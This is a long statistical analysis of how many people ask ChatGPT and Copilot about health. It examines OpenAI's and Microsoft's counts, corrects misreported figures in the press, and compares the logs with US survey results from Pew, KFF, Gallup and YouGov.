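Growth in ChatGPT's weekly users and in the share of them asking about health could both have contributed to the increase. How much each contributed depends mainly on the number of weekly users in January. The table shows the calculation for 800 million (the old figure), 865 million (the estimate) and 900 million (the upper limit), assuming 1 billion weekly users in July.

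| Weekly users in January | Share asking about health in January | July askers if that share had not changed | Increase from more users | Increase from a larger share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 million | 28.8% | 288 million | 58 million | 12 million |
| 865 million | 26.6% | 266 million | 36 million | 34 million |
| 900 million | 25.6% | 256 million | 26 million | 44 million |

The middle row is the best estimate, with about half the increase coming from each source. The share who ask about health probably rose, by about three percentage points, but rounding in any of the totals could change that figure considerably. OpenAI's analysts may also have changed the classifier between the two counts. The July post refers to "health-related questions" rather than "health and wellness" and includes no explanation of the method.

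Even if the share really rose, people may not have become more willing to ask a chatbot about their health. Someone who sends more messages on every subject is more likely to ask at least one health question in a given week. In the example with uneven use and blocks of three messages, if everyone sends 20% more messages with no change in what they prefer to ask about, the share who ask about health rises from 23% to 26%, which is nearly all of the estimated rise.

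Later user totals are harder to compare with the health figures because they cover different things. On 6 August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) gave the number of people using ChatGPT as "more than 1 billion people" but didn't specify a time period. The company also announced more than 1 billion active users that summer, but this count included its programming tool Codex and other products, according to CTV News. Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* reported an estimate by the research firm Sensor Tower that the app had passed 1 billion monthly users in May. A monthly total includes people who open the app only once or twice in four weeks, so dividing the weekly number of people asking about health by it would understate their share.

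OpenAI reported 1.2 billion total weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* on 29 September. July's 300 million people asking about health equal 25% of that total, but the two counts are from different months, so this doesn't show that the share fell back to its January level. If 30% of September's users asked about health, that would be 360 million people, but this is an extrapolation, not a figure OpenAI measured.

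### Misquoted figures

Several publications misreported what OpenAI had counted. Like Becker's Hospital Review, The Decoder's *More than five percent of ChatGPT messages worldwide are about health* described the 40 million people worldwide as Americans, citing the report OpenAI had shared with Axios. In July, eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026) reported a count of people as a count of questions. eMarketer confused a percentage with a number of messages.

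| Publication | What it printed | What OpenAI had published |
|---|---|---|
| Becker's Hospital Review | More than 40 million Americans ask about healthcare daily | More than 40 million people worldwide |
| The Decoder | 40 million Americans ask medical questions daily | More than 40 million people worldwide |
| eWeek | More than 300 million health questions a week, up from 230 million | More than 300 million people a week, up from 230 million |
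| eMarketer | Wyoming sent the most health messages from hospital deserts | Wyoming had the highest percentage; Oregon sent the most messages |

If about 11% of health messages come from the United States, as the state tables suggest, and each American asker sends about as many as askers elsewhere, then 4 or 5 million of the 40 million daily askers are American. The two publications would then have overstated the number of Americans by a factor of eight or more.

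eWeek's error makes the activity look smaller than it is. At 4.5 messages each, 300 million people would send about 1.35 billion health messages a week, more than four times the number of questions in the article. Wyoming was 35th among the states by number of messages, with about a sixteenth of Oregon's total.

In November 2026, OpenAI published another 40 million figure, this one for caregivers. It could be confused with the January figure, but it counts messages.

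### Microsoft's 50 million questions

On 12 March 2026, Microsoft launched a health service inside its chatbot, Copilot. *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026), published that day, says the company's consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day. This is larger than OpenAI's 40 million a day, but OpenAI's figure counts people rather than questions.

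The 50 million also includes questions put to products other than Copilot. *Health Check*, Microsoft's own study of health conversations by Tolmachev, Costa-Gomes and Sounderajah, describes it as a total for consumer products "including Bing and Copilot". Bing is a search engine, so the figure presumably includes many ordinary searches for a symptom or a nearby clinic. Fortune (2026) credited the questions to Microsoft's "Copilot tool" across its products, which could lead readers to think people asked a chatbot all of them. Microsoft hasn't published how many came through each product.

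The unit is also uncertain. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* gives the same number, over 50 million a day across products like Bing and Copilot, but describes it as "health-related sessions" rather than questions. A session can contain several questions, so both descriptions can be exact only if nearly every session contains only one.

Microsoft's figure of 50 million questions a day is most comparable to ChatGPT's daily health messages. At 0.9 billion a week, those come to about 130 million a day, more than twice Microsoft's figure. But a ChatGPT message may be only a reply to the chatbot's own question, such as "yes, since Tuesday", which Microsoft may not count as a question. Converting Microsoft's figure to people is no more reliable. If its users asked an average of 3.2 questions on each day they asked any, like the average estimated for ChatGPT, the 50 million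 would come from about 16 million people. The number of people would be higher if search engine users ask fewer questions each, as they may well do.

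## What people ask about

OpenAI has published counts for a few health subjects, such as insurance, but no full breakdown of its users' health questions. Microsoft has published one for its chatbot, Copilot, in which fewer than one in five health conversations are clearly about the symptoms, illness or treatment of the user or someone close to them. The true share is probably higher, because some people ask a general question for a personal reason. The share also seems to be higher on ChatGPT, at least in the four countries outside researchers have studied. Even so, much of what companies count as "health" is general information, exercise, paperwork and coursework.

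### Half a million Copilot conversations

*How people use Copilot for Health*, by Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), analysed a random sample of more than 500,000 health conversations from January 2026, the month of OpenAI's announcement. The sample excluded business and educational accounts. About 22% of the conversations came from the United States, and about 45% were in English.

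Microsoft removes personal details in two stages. Software first deletes details such as names, phone numbers, addresses, passport numbers and bank details. A language model then writes a short English summary of each conversation's topic and purpose, without the user's own words. All later analysis uses these summaries, so no researcher sees the original chat. The summaries protect users well, but they may leave out a passing remark, such as "my doctor has just put me on this", that would show that a seemingly general question was personal.

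One classifier picked out conversations mainly about health and fitness, and another labeled each with one of 12 "intents" (purposes) from a list written by clinicians at Microsoft. The published shares cover ten of the intents, excluding the two for other health matters and for conversations that turned out not to be about health.

| Purpose | Typical content | Share of health conversations |
|---|---|---|
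| Health information and education | How a medicine works, what causes a disease | 40.7% |
| Research and academic support | Literature reviews, exam preparation | 11.6% |
| Symptoms and health concerns | New symptoms, test results | 10.9% |
| Medical paperwork | Forms, letters, notes | 9.8% |
| Fitness, lifestyle and coaching | Meal plans, training, sleep | 9.0% |
| Conditions and care | Medication, living with an illness | 8.0% |
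| Emotional wellbeing | Stress, coping strategies | 3.9% |
| Finding and arranging care | Nearby clinics, appointments | 3.1% |
| Insurance and costs | Cover, bills, reimbursement | 2.7% |
| Apps and devices | Setting up a fitness tracker | 0.4% |

Academic work and paperwork together make up 21% of the total, slightly more than symptoms and conditions. These figures include students revising for anatomy exams and receptionists drafting referral letters. If OpenAI's classifier treats such messages the same way, these people would also count among the 230 million who ask ChatGPT about health each week.

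The figure for emotional wellbeing is probably too low. The health study started from conversations under "Health and Fitness", but *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists Microsoft's general topics, and these include a separate one, "Personal Growth and Wellness", that covers mental health. Many chats about anxiety or low mood may therefore have been left out of the sample. Food and beauty also have their own topics, whereas OpenAI's published category groups beauty with health.

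Microsoft's clinicians also checked the classifier's labels on a sample of conversations available for human review. The paper reports that they agreed with the labels, but doesn't give the rate of agreement or the number of conversations checked.

### How many want medical advice

Symptoms (10.9%) and conditions (8.0%) together make up the "nearly one in five" that Microsoft emphasises. These are the conversations most like a visit to a doctor. About a third of the conversations about symptoms concern something new or unexpected, and another 13% are requests for a plain explanation of a laboratory result or scan. The largest group of conversations about conditions concerns medicines, supplements and treatments. Others are about caring for a minor injury at home or living with a chronic illness day to day.

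Costa-Gomes and colleagues regard one in five as a likely minimum. Someone who asks about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, may be taking it or may only be curious. When the conversation doesn't show which, the classifier assigns the general label.

Questions about how particular treatments work make up 18.8% of the general category, and questions about the causes, symptoms and risk factors of diseases make up 11.9%. If all of these were really personal, the share of conversations seeking something like medical advice would rise from 19% to 31%. Counting the whole general category would raise it to nearly 60%, which is too high because the category includes explanations of anatomy and general advice on healthy eating. The paper describes the category as "dominated by" specific treatments and conditions, although these two groups account for less than a third of it.

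The best evidence about ChatGPT comes from chat histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated for research. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted the health conversations using Microsoft's 12 purposes. Symptoms and conditions made up roughly 30%, compared with 19% on Copilot. Leaving out academic work and paperwork would raise Copilot's share to only 24%, so they explain only part of the difference. The rest could come from differences in country, product or labelling, or from the kind of people who sell their chat histories on a crowdsourcing site.

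The four countries also differ a good deal. General information accounted for 49% of health conversations in Nigeria and 28% in Brazil. Emotional wellbeing accounted for less than 2% in Nigeria and 17% in Brazil. A worldwide breakdown, even if OpenAI published one, would hide these differences.

People also mention their health while asking about other things. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched most of the same donated histories for personal health details in conversations on any subject. They found them in 21% of all conversations, although health was the subject of only 5.4% to 11.6%, depending on the country. Their definition was broad enough to include diet, sleep and exercise habits, and a language model did the labelling. But the gap is plausible, since a person choosing an office chair may well mention a bad back. A company that counted every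 message mentioning the user's health would get a much larger number than one that counted only requests for health information.

### How people phrase their questions

Microsoft's summaries don't preserve what people typed. The best source for their exact words is an older, smaller collection. In *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues searched two public datasets of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for conversations in which people genuinely wanted health information.

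This took several rounds of filtering. A language model removed conversations that were not about health, along with school essays, fiction and sexual content, which left about 37,000. A stricter instruction with worked examples cut these to about 16,000. Further checks and removing duplicates left about 11,000 conversations, with 25,000 user messages. An expert who reviewed a test set of 300 conversations would have kept 85% of those the model kept. The researchers had chosen to lean toward including doubtful cases. The collection can't be used to measure what share of all health chats seek advice, because the filtering removed school essays.

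More than half of the conversations (55%) had only one user message. Requests for information were almost four times as common as any other kind of message, and the most frequent requests were about treatments and lifestyle. Mental health was among the three most common subjects, along with general health and diet, which is another reason to doubt that it makes up only 4% of health use. People asking about mental health were more likely to begin by describing their problem.

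About 23% of the messages asking about treatment were leading questions, in which the person already had a treatment in mind. They asked, for example, whether a particular drug would work for their condition, rather than what would work best. Two clinicians each reviewed 75 of these messages. One judged that 26 asked about an inappropriate treatment and the other judged that 28 did, but they agreed on only 18. These typically asked for the right dose of a herb or supplement that is not an accepted treatment. In one, a parent wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home.

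These conversations are all in English, and some are several years old. The users knew others might read what they wrote, which probably discouraged the most private questions. Some people also pretend to be doctors to get around a chatbot's restrictions, so it can be hard to tell a patient from a professional.

### Shares of conversations and numbers of people

Multiplying Microsoft's 19% by 230 million doesn't give the number of people who ask ChatGPT about symptoms or conditions each week, because 19% is a share of conversations and 230 million is a number of people. This is true even if people use the two chatbots in exactly the same way.

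The share of conversations about a topic doesn't show how many people ask about it. Suppose five people each have five health conversations in a week. If each person asks about symptoms once and recipes four times, a fifth of the conversations are about symptoms, and all five people have asked about them. The share of conversations is the same if one person asks only about symptoms and the other four ask only about recipes, but then only one person in five has asked about symptoms.

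OpenAI's figures suggest that most people who ask ChatGPT about health in a given week do so on only one day, which limits the error from treating a share of that week's conversations as a share of people. If 60% of them had one health conversation and the rest had two, and each conversation had a 19% chance of being about symptoms or conditions, about 25% would ask about these at least once, or 58 million people rather than 43 million. With a 30% chance, as in the donated ChatGPT histories, it would be 88 million. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the number of conversations per person or the mix of subjects worldwide, so none of these figures is a usable estimate.

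The same problem affects every row of the table. A person who asks about a diet on Monday and a blood test on Friday belongs in two rows, so the shares of people would add up to more than 100%.

### Insurance and hospital deserts

In its January report, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT receives between 1.6 and 1.9 million messages a week about health insurance, including questions about comparing plans, understanding prices, disputing bills and making claims. This figure covers only the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reveals 600,000 weekly health queries from hospital deserts*, so it should be compared with all American health messages.

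The state tables in the report work out to about 125 million of those a week. BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day* reported that Americans sent about 330 million of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts in July 2025. If 5% of those were about health, Americans sent about 115 million health prompts a week, which is close to the figure from the state tables.

Insurance therefore accounts for roughly 1.3% to 1.7% of American health messages. The insurance count covers only the United States, so it shouldn't be divided by the worldwide total of about 1.1 billion health messages, which would give less than 0.2%. On Copilot, insurance and costs make up 2.7% of health conversations, even though most of its users are outside the United States. This doesn't show that Copilot's users care more about insurance, because Microsoft's category may be wider and Microsoft counted conversations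 rather than messages.

A small share can still include some very important messages. OpenAI's report describes Rich Kaplan, a Seattle man with a rare clotting disease, whose insurer refused to pay for a therapy his clinician recommended. He used ChatGPT to find studies and write a review of them for his appeal, which he won in arbitration. OpenAI chose this case for its report, and the case doesn't show how many appeals succeed.

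The report's other American count covers hospital deserts, where people send about 580,000 healthcare messages a week, or about 0.5% of the American total. Two publications misread this number. The Decoder described it as part of the two million insurance messages, but it is a separate count covering every healthcare subject. TechTarget's *Patients send 2M messages to ChatGPT. How can docs respond?* treated it as a four-week total, but OpenAI gave it as a weekly average over four weeks.

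OpenAI presents these messages as evidence that ChatGPT helps close gaps in access to care. To show that people far from a hospital rely on it more than others do, the company would need to say how many of its users live in such places. If these people make up 0.5% of American users, they ask about health as often as everyone else. Similarly, Wyoming comes first in OpenAI's ranking by share, but this may only reflect how many of its residents live far from a hospital. The definition of a desert also ignores doctors' offices, so a town with a good family doctor but no hospital nearby still counts as one.

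### Questions on behalf of someone else

Many people ask on behalf of a relative. In the Copilot study, about 80% of the conversations on symptoms and conditions were about the user, and one in seven were about a dependent, such as a child or an ageing parent. Microsoft is therefore a little imprecise when it describes these conversations as people discussing "their own" symptoms.

OpenAI estimates that people in the United States send ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Academy Launches Free ChatGPT Workshops for Caregivers in Five U.S. Cities* (2026). The estimate covers 9 to 29 October, and OpenAI published it on 10 November 2026 when it announced the workshops.

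If Americans still sent 125 million health messages a week in October, 40 million would be 32% of them. If the total had grown by 30%, as the number of people worldwide asking about health each week did between January and July, the share would be about 25%. Both shares are well above Copilot's one in seven, but Microsoft's figure covers only symptoms and conditions, while OpenAI's covers all healthcare, including a father's insurance form or a friend's hospital appointment.

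OpenAI also counted messages, while Microsoft counted conversations, so a long chat that Microsoft would count once might count twenty times in OpenAI's data. Chats about a sick relative may be long because the situation can need a lot of explaining. The January report includes the case of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost some of her vision. Santoso described the symptoms and the advice her mother had already received, and ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. She later used it for help with her mother's recovery.

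EconoTimes noted in *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026) that the company did not explain how it identified these messages. The senders might include a nurse asking about a patient, or somebody who asks once about a neighbour's sprained ankle. If each sender wrote 4.5 such messages a week, the average estimated earlier for all health questions, there would be about 9 million senders.

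In the donated histories, women's health conversations were more often about a dependent than men's were in Nigeria (11% compared with 1%), Pakistan (9% and 4%) and Brazil (6% and 1%), but the share was 3% for both in India. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that asking for dependents was most common among people aged 26 to 35. They caution that such conversations are rare and that most of the women who account for the difference are in that age group, so the effects of age and sex are hard to separate.

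### Seven in ten outside clinic hours

OpenAI also reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States are outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm local time. It presents this as a sign that people look for information when clinics are shut, but most of the week is outside clinic hours.

A clinic open from 8am to 5pm on weekdays is closed for 123 of the week's 168 hours, or 73% of the time. If people asked about health at a constant rate day and night, 73% of their conversations would fall outside clinic hours, slightly more than OpenAI found.

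People mostly ask while they are awake, so the comparison is fairer without the night. The table uses assumed waking hours of 7am to 11pm. It also includes figures based on the same clinic hours every day, because OpenAI's definition doesn't mention weekends.

| Days that count as clinic days | Outside clinic hours, as a share of the whole week | Outside clinic hours, as a share of waking time |
|---|---|---|
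| Monday to Friday | 73% | 60% |
| Every day | 63% | 44% |

Seven in ten is higher than either figure for the share of waking time when clinics are shut. If clinics open only on weekdays, people would be asking about 1.6 times as often per waking hour when clinics are shut as when they are open. If clinics open every day, people would be asking three times as often. So people probably do tend to ask more in the evening or at weekends.

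Closed clinics may be one reason people ask ChatGPT about health outside the hours of 8am to 5pm. Most adults are also at work or studying for much of that time, and they may save all kinds of personal questions for later. OpenAI hasn't published the share of non-health conversations outside those hours for comparison.

Microsoft's data show how the mix of health questions changes during the day, but not how many people ask at each hour. Emotional wellbeing makes up 3.4% of health conversations before the evening, 4.3% in the evening and 5.2% at night, according to Tolmachev and colleagues. Questions about symptoms also make up a larger share at night, while academic work and paperwork make up a smaller share.

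Some of this happens because a fall in one share raises the others. If academic work and paperwork, about 21% of the total, fell by half at night and nothing else changed, emotional wellbeing would rise from 3.4% to 3.8%. If both disappeared, it would reach 4.3%. The actual figure at night is 5.2%, so people do ask more emotional questions at that time, relative to other health questions.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues point out that clinics and other services are hardest to reach at these hours, but they also offer other explanations. People have more time to reflect in the evening, and earlier research found that negative moods tend to build up over the day and peak in the evening. The device probably matters too. People use Copilot mostly on computers during the day and on phones at night, and questions about symptoms and conditions are twice as common on phones, while academic and research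 questions are three times as common on computers.

The earlier Copilot study, which covered 37.5 million conversations from January to September 2025, found that health and fitness was the most common topic on phones at every hour of the day. Because that includes the hours when clinics are open, it is weak evidence that closed clinics aren't the main reason people ask, although health's share of conversations could have changed a good deal over the day without affecting its rank.

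OpenAI could test its explanation with its existing data by checking when people ask about other personal matters, such as recipes or holidays. If seven in ten of those conversations also fall outside 8am to 5pm, the health figure mainly shows when people have time to use ChatGPT.

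## How many people tell pollsters they use AI for health

Polls of American adults between October 2025 and July 2026 found that anywhere from 7% to 60% use AI for health. Most of that variation comes from differences in the questions. The result most comparable to OpenAI's weekly count is from May 2026, when 20% of adults said they use AI tools for health information at least once a week. That is about 53 million people, which is compatible with OpenAI's figure if Americans make up no more than about a quarter of the 230 million, but OpenAI has not published the American share.

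### Seven polls

The lowest figure comes from Pew Research Center. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reported that 7% of adults get health information from AI chatbots often or extremely often. In the full results, 5% chose "often" and 2% chose "extremely often" (Pew Research Center, 2026). In a later Pew poll, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons, such as understanding a lab result (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). At that time, 51% of adults used chatbots for any purpose (Pew Research Center, 2026).

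KFF, a nonprofit that researches American health policy, ran two polls in 2026. In March, KFF (2026) reported that 32% of adults had turned to AI for health information or advice in the past year. In June, KFF (2026) reported that 29% do so at least once a month, up from 17% in its 2024 poll. The full results of the second poll, conducted in May and published separately (KFF, 2026), show that 20% do so weekly.

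*Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, describes a survey by Gallup and the nonprofit West Health in which 25% said they use AI for health. The polling company YouGov found that 8% had turned to AI before any other source. The highest figure is from OpenAI's January report, which found that three in five had used AI for health in the previous three months.

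| Poll | Sample | Method | Question | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 20–26 October 2025 | 5,111 US adults | Panel recruited at random | "How often do you get health information from each of the following?" (one of seven sources was "AI chatbots like ChatGPT or Gemini") | None given | 7% often or extremely often; 22% at least sometimes |
| Gallup, 27 October–22 December 2025, from Raynes and Maese | 5,660 US adults | Panel recruited at random; web or paper | Used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice (article gives no exact wording) | Unclear | 25% |
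| OpenAI, published January 2026 | Described as US adults; number not given in the text | Not given in the text | Used AI tools "for their health or healthcare" | Past three months | Three in five |
| KFF, 24 February–2 March 2026 | 1,343 US adults | Random panel plus random prepaid mobile numbers; web or phone | Sought information or advice about physical or mental health from an AI tool or chatbot (paraphrase) | Past year | 32% (29% physical, 16% mental) |
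| KFF, 7–31 May 2026 | 2,480 US adults | Random addresses plus random prepaid mobile numbers; web or phone | "How often, if at all, do you use" AI tools or chatbots "to find health information and advice?" | Usual frequency | 20% at least weekly; 29% at least monthly |
| Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Panel recruited at random; web or phone | "Do you ever use" AI chatbots for eight "health and medical reasons" | Ever | 34% for at least one |
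| YouGov, 15–17 July 2026 | 2,494 US adults | Online, weighted to match the population | Where people first turned for health information (paraphrase) | Past three months | 8% turned to AI first |

Pew, Gallup and KFF use probability-based samples, drawing respondents at random from the population, so they can generalise the results with a known margin of error. That margin is about 2 to 3 percentage points, so sampling error explains very little of the gap between 7% and 60%.

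### Where to draw the line

Answers to KFF's May question cover nearly the whole range. Of the adults polled, 7% said they use AI for health information every day, 13% at least once a week, 9% at least once a month, 31% occasionally and 41% never. A report quoting this poll could accurately give the share of users as 7%, 20%, 29% or 60%, depending on how often someone must use AI to qualify as a user.

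Pew's October scale works the same way. On it, 7% answered "often" or "extremely often", 15% "sometimes" and 18% "rarely", so 40% get health information from chatbots at least occasionally. Pew's 7% and KFF's 7% measure different things, since "often" has no fixed meaning. In the same Pew poll, a third of adults said they get health information from any source only a few times a month. One of them who asks a chatbot every time might well answer "often".

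The June Pew poll found a share of 34%, compared with 40% in October, although chatbot use had not fallen. The likely reason is that in June, Pew first asked whether people ever use a chatbot, and put the health questions only to those who said yes. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about a sore knee once, months earlier, could have answered "rarely" in October but "no" to the general question in June. About two in three of those who got the health questions chose at least one of the eight reasons.

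YouGov's 8% is low because it counts only people who turn to AI first for health information. It leaves out people who search Google and then ask ChatGPT to explain what they found. In the same survey, 18% had used AI to understand symptoms.

### What people count as AI

Pew asked about chatbots, while OpenAI, KFF and Gallup asked about AI tools, a wider term. Gallup also asked recent users which types of tools they had used. In West Health-Gallup's *Types of AI tools used for health-related information (last 30 days)*, 61% had used a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, and 55% had used AI built into a web search, such as the summary Google shows above its links. Smaller shares had used a wearable device with AI features (17%) or didn't know what they had used (7%).

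People could choose several answers, so these groups overlap. But up to 39% of the people Gallup counts as recent AI health users may not have used a general chatbot, in which case they would not appear in OpenAI's logs.

In KFF's March poll, 68% of adults said they had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year. KFF points out that many of them probably read AI-generated search summaries they hadn't asked for. One person might call this using AI and another might call it using Google, so a poll on "AI tools" partly measures how people label a search.

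### Gallup's 25%

Gallup's published results include a larger figure than the one in the headlines. Raynes and Maese write that 25% of adults "have used" AI for health information, with no time limit. *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), an Associated Press story printed in The Star, reports that a quarter of adults had done so in the past 30 days.

The detailed results suggest that the 30-day share is closer to 40%. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* reports that 24% of respondents had used AI for nutrition or exercise. Despite the word "ever" in the title, the question covers the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese report that 59% of recent health users had used AI for nutrition or exercise. If those people are 24% of all adults, then recent users are 24 / 0.59, or 41%, of adults. The same calculation gives 40% for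 physical symptoms, and between 39% and 42% for the other four topics that have both figures.

This assumes that the 24% is a share of all adults, which the results page does not specify. Two other figures support this assumption. Gallup estimates that 14% of recent users, or 14 million adults, skipped a visit to a doctor or other provider because of what AI told them. That implies about 100 million recent users, or 38% of adults. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* reports that 2,407 of the 5,660 people in the sample, or 43% before weighting, answered the question about skipped visits.

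The share of people who have ever used AI for health can be 25%, when 40% used it in the past month, only if the two questions defined health differently, which they probably did. *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), a West Health press release, describes the 25% as using AI for "physical or mental healthcare information or advice", whereas the later questions listed specific topics, including diet and exercise. A list also reminds people of things they had forgotten. Someone who says no to a general question about healthcare may see "medication side effects" on the list and remember looking some up last week.

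If 61% of this larger group used a general chatbot, about 24% of adults used one for health in a month. That is close to the 22% in Pew's October poll who get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, though Pew didn't ask about a fixed period.

### OpenAI's three in five

OpenAI's 60% figure is hard to assess because two descriptions of the survey conflict. The company's report attributes the result to adults in the United States, but Axios described a survey "of ChatGPT users" conducted with Knit, an AI-powered research tool.

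The two descriptions may refer to different parts of one survey. According to TechRadar, the report's chart of how people use AI for health is based on 1,042 US adults who had used it for healthcare in the past three months. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* gives the three in five as a share of US adults, but the other findings, such as the 55% who checked symptoms, as shares of those who had used AI for their health. OpenAI seems to have asked a larger group whether they had used AI for health, then asked the other questions only of those who had. If the 1,042 were three-fifths of that group, it had about 1,740 people. Axios could then have been loosely describing the 1,042, many of whom presumably used ChatGPT.

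The documents most naturally read as saying that three in five of all adults had used AI tools for health within three months, but other surveys fit better if the figure means three in five chatbot users. Pew found in February 2026 that 49% of adults use AI chatbots. Three in five of those users would be about 29% of all adults, in line with KFF. Three in five of all adults would be more than the share who told Pew they use a chatbot for anything. That is possible, because "AI tools" covers more than chatbots. But Gallup, which also asked about AI tools, found that about 70% of adults had ever used one for any purpose, so six in seven of those people would have had to use AI for health within three months.

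YouGov's July survey provides another check because it also asked about a three-month period. OpenAI's results imply that 33% of adults had used AI for symptoms in that time (55% of the 60% who had used it for health), almost twice YouGov's 18%. If the same 55% applied to YouGov's respondents, its 18% would imply that about 33% of adults had used AI for health, compared with OpenAI's 60%. YouGov's text at one point describes the 18% as a share of people who had used AI for health, but that seems to be a mistake, since 18% would be oddly low for their most common reason.

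The available evidence doesn't show whom OpenAI surveyed. Its respondents probably used AI more than the average American, either because the company chose ChatGPT users or because people willing to take an online survey are more comfortable with AI tools. The best evidence supporting OpenAI is that 60% of adults told KFF in May that they use AI for health at least occasionally. But "occasionally" doesn't specify a time period, and KFF ran its poll at least four months after OpenAI's survey.

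### A third in a year, nearly a third in a month

KFF's two results are surprisingly close. If 32% had used AI for health in the past year and 29% use it every month, about nine in ten of the year's users would be monthly users, and hardly anyone would have asked once or twice and stopped. The results are still compatible, since everyone who uses AI for health monthly has also used it in the past year.

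KFF's May results show that this is wrong. The 31% who use AI for health "occasionally" outnumber those who use it at least monthly, and most of them have presumably done so within the past year. Adding them would bring the yearly share to near 60%, not 32%. Random error can't explain this gap, because each poll has a margin of about 3 points, so the difference between them has a margin of √(3² + 3²), or about 4 points. Growth can't explain it either, since KFF's monthly share rose by 12 points over almost two years and the two surveys were about ten weeks apart.

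The wording probably explains most of the difference. In March, KFF asked whether people had sought advice from particular sources in the past year, including search engines and health professionals. A person who had read an AI summary in Google could say yes to search and no to AI. In May, the only other source in the question was social media, so that person could not report it as search. Someone who tried a chatbot once in 2024 might also answer "occasionally" to avoid saying "never". KFF also drew most March respondents from a standing panel and most May respondents from a fresh sample of addresses.

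So subtracting one result from the other doesn't show that only 3% of adults ask AI about health less than once a month.

The March figures come from the same people, so they can be combined. If 29% asked about physical health, 16% about mental health and 32% about at least one of them, then 13% (29 + 16 − 32) asked about both, and only 3% asked about mental health alone.

The comparison with 2024 is also fairly reliable, because KFF asked about frequency in the same way both times. Daily use hardly changed, going from 6% to 7%. The share who answered "at least once a week" rose from 7% to 13%, "at least once a month" from 4% to 9%, and "occasionally" from 19% to 31%. Most of the growth came from people who ask now and then, which fits OpenAI's figures, where most people who ask about health in a given week do so on only one day.

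### From percentages to people

West Health says 25% of adults is just over 66 million people, which implies an adult population of about 265 million. On that basis, the 32% of adults who told KFF they had asked AI about health in a year is about 85 million people, including 77 million who asked about physical health and 42 million who asked about mental health. The 29% who use AI for health at least monthly is also about 77 million, and the 20% who use it at least weekly is 53 million. A margin of error of 3 percentage points is about 8 million people either way.

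Only the weekly number is comparable to the 230 million, which is also a weekly figure. The 85 million covers a whole year, so using it would make the American share look much larger than it could be.

The 53 million includes users of any AI tool, so at most 53 million people use ChatGPT, or 23% of the 230 million. Among Gallup's recent users, 61% had used a general chatbot, which would be 32 million people, or 14%. The number who use ChatGPT should be lower still, because some of those people use only Gemini, Copilot or another competitor.

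The table reverses the calculation. The American shares in the first column are assumptions, chosen to show what each would mean.

| Assumed US share of the 230 million | Americans asking ChatGPT about health each week | As a share of US adults | As a share of KFF's 53 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 million | 9% | 43% |
| 13% | 30 million | 11% | 56% |
| 20% | 46 million | 17% | 87% |
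| 25% | 58 million | 22% | 108% |
| 50% | 115 million | 43% | 217% |

Americans clearly make up less than half of the 230 million. If they made up 25%, more Americans would be using ChatGPT for health each week than KFF found using all AI tools combined, though that share is just within the margin of error. If they made up 20%, nearly every American who uses AI for health weekly would have to be using ChatGPT.

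An American share of 10% to 13% fits best, and separate evidence supports it. The state tables in OpenAI's January report suggest that Americans send about 11% of ChatGPT's health messages, and they sent about 13% of all its prompts in July 2025. These are shares of messages, so they match the share of people only if Americans send about as many health messages each as users elsewhere. If they do, 25 to 30 million Americans asked ChatGPT about health each week in January, about half of KFF's weekly users.

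OpenAI's figure of 230 million predates KFF's May survey. If the count grew steadily towards July's 300 million, it had probably reached around 275 million by May. That would lower the maximum American share from 23% to 19%, which is still well above 13%.

### When people misjudge their own habits

Polls depend on what people remember and are willing to report, and KFF's daily figure looks too high. It implies that 7 per cent of US adults, or about 19 million people, use AI for health every day. OpenAI's daily and weekly counts imply that at most about 13 million people worldwide use ChatGPT for health every day.

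Some of the 19 million may use other products. A smartwatch that comments on its owner's sleep each morning could count as an AI tool used daily. But Pew's October poll suggests that some people also exaggerated. Only 11% of adults told Pew they get health information from any source nearly every day, including doctors, friends, news and websites. Most of those people are unlikely to have been consulting AI daily a few months later.

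Weekly users also report more frequent use than OpenAI's logs show. If 7% of adults use AI for health every day and another 13% at least one day a week, the average for the whole group is at least (7 × 7 + 13 × 1) / 20, or 3.1 days a week. In OpenAI's logs, the average for ChatGPT is 1.2 to 1.4 days. People who ask several times during an illness and then not at all for a month may report how often they ask when ill as their usual frequency.

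If polls also overstate weekly use, and the true figure were 15% instead of 20%, there would be 40 million weekly users in the US, and Americans could make up no more than 17% of the 230 million.

Other errors make poll figures too low compared with those from logs. People who use ChatGPT for coursework or insurance letters may not think of this as finding "health information and advice", but OpenAI's classifier may well count these uses. People also forget passing questions. The polls cover only adults, while OpenAI has not said whether its 230 million includes teenagers.

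### What a match with the polls can confirm

About 20% of American adults told pollsters they use AI for health each week, which supports the rough size of OpenAI's figure. If only 2% had told KFF this, Americans could not have made up even 10% of the 230 million, and that total would have required a very unusual distribution of users worldwide.

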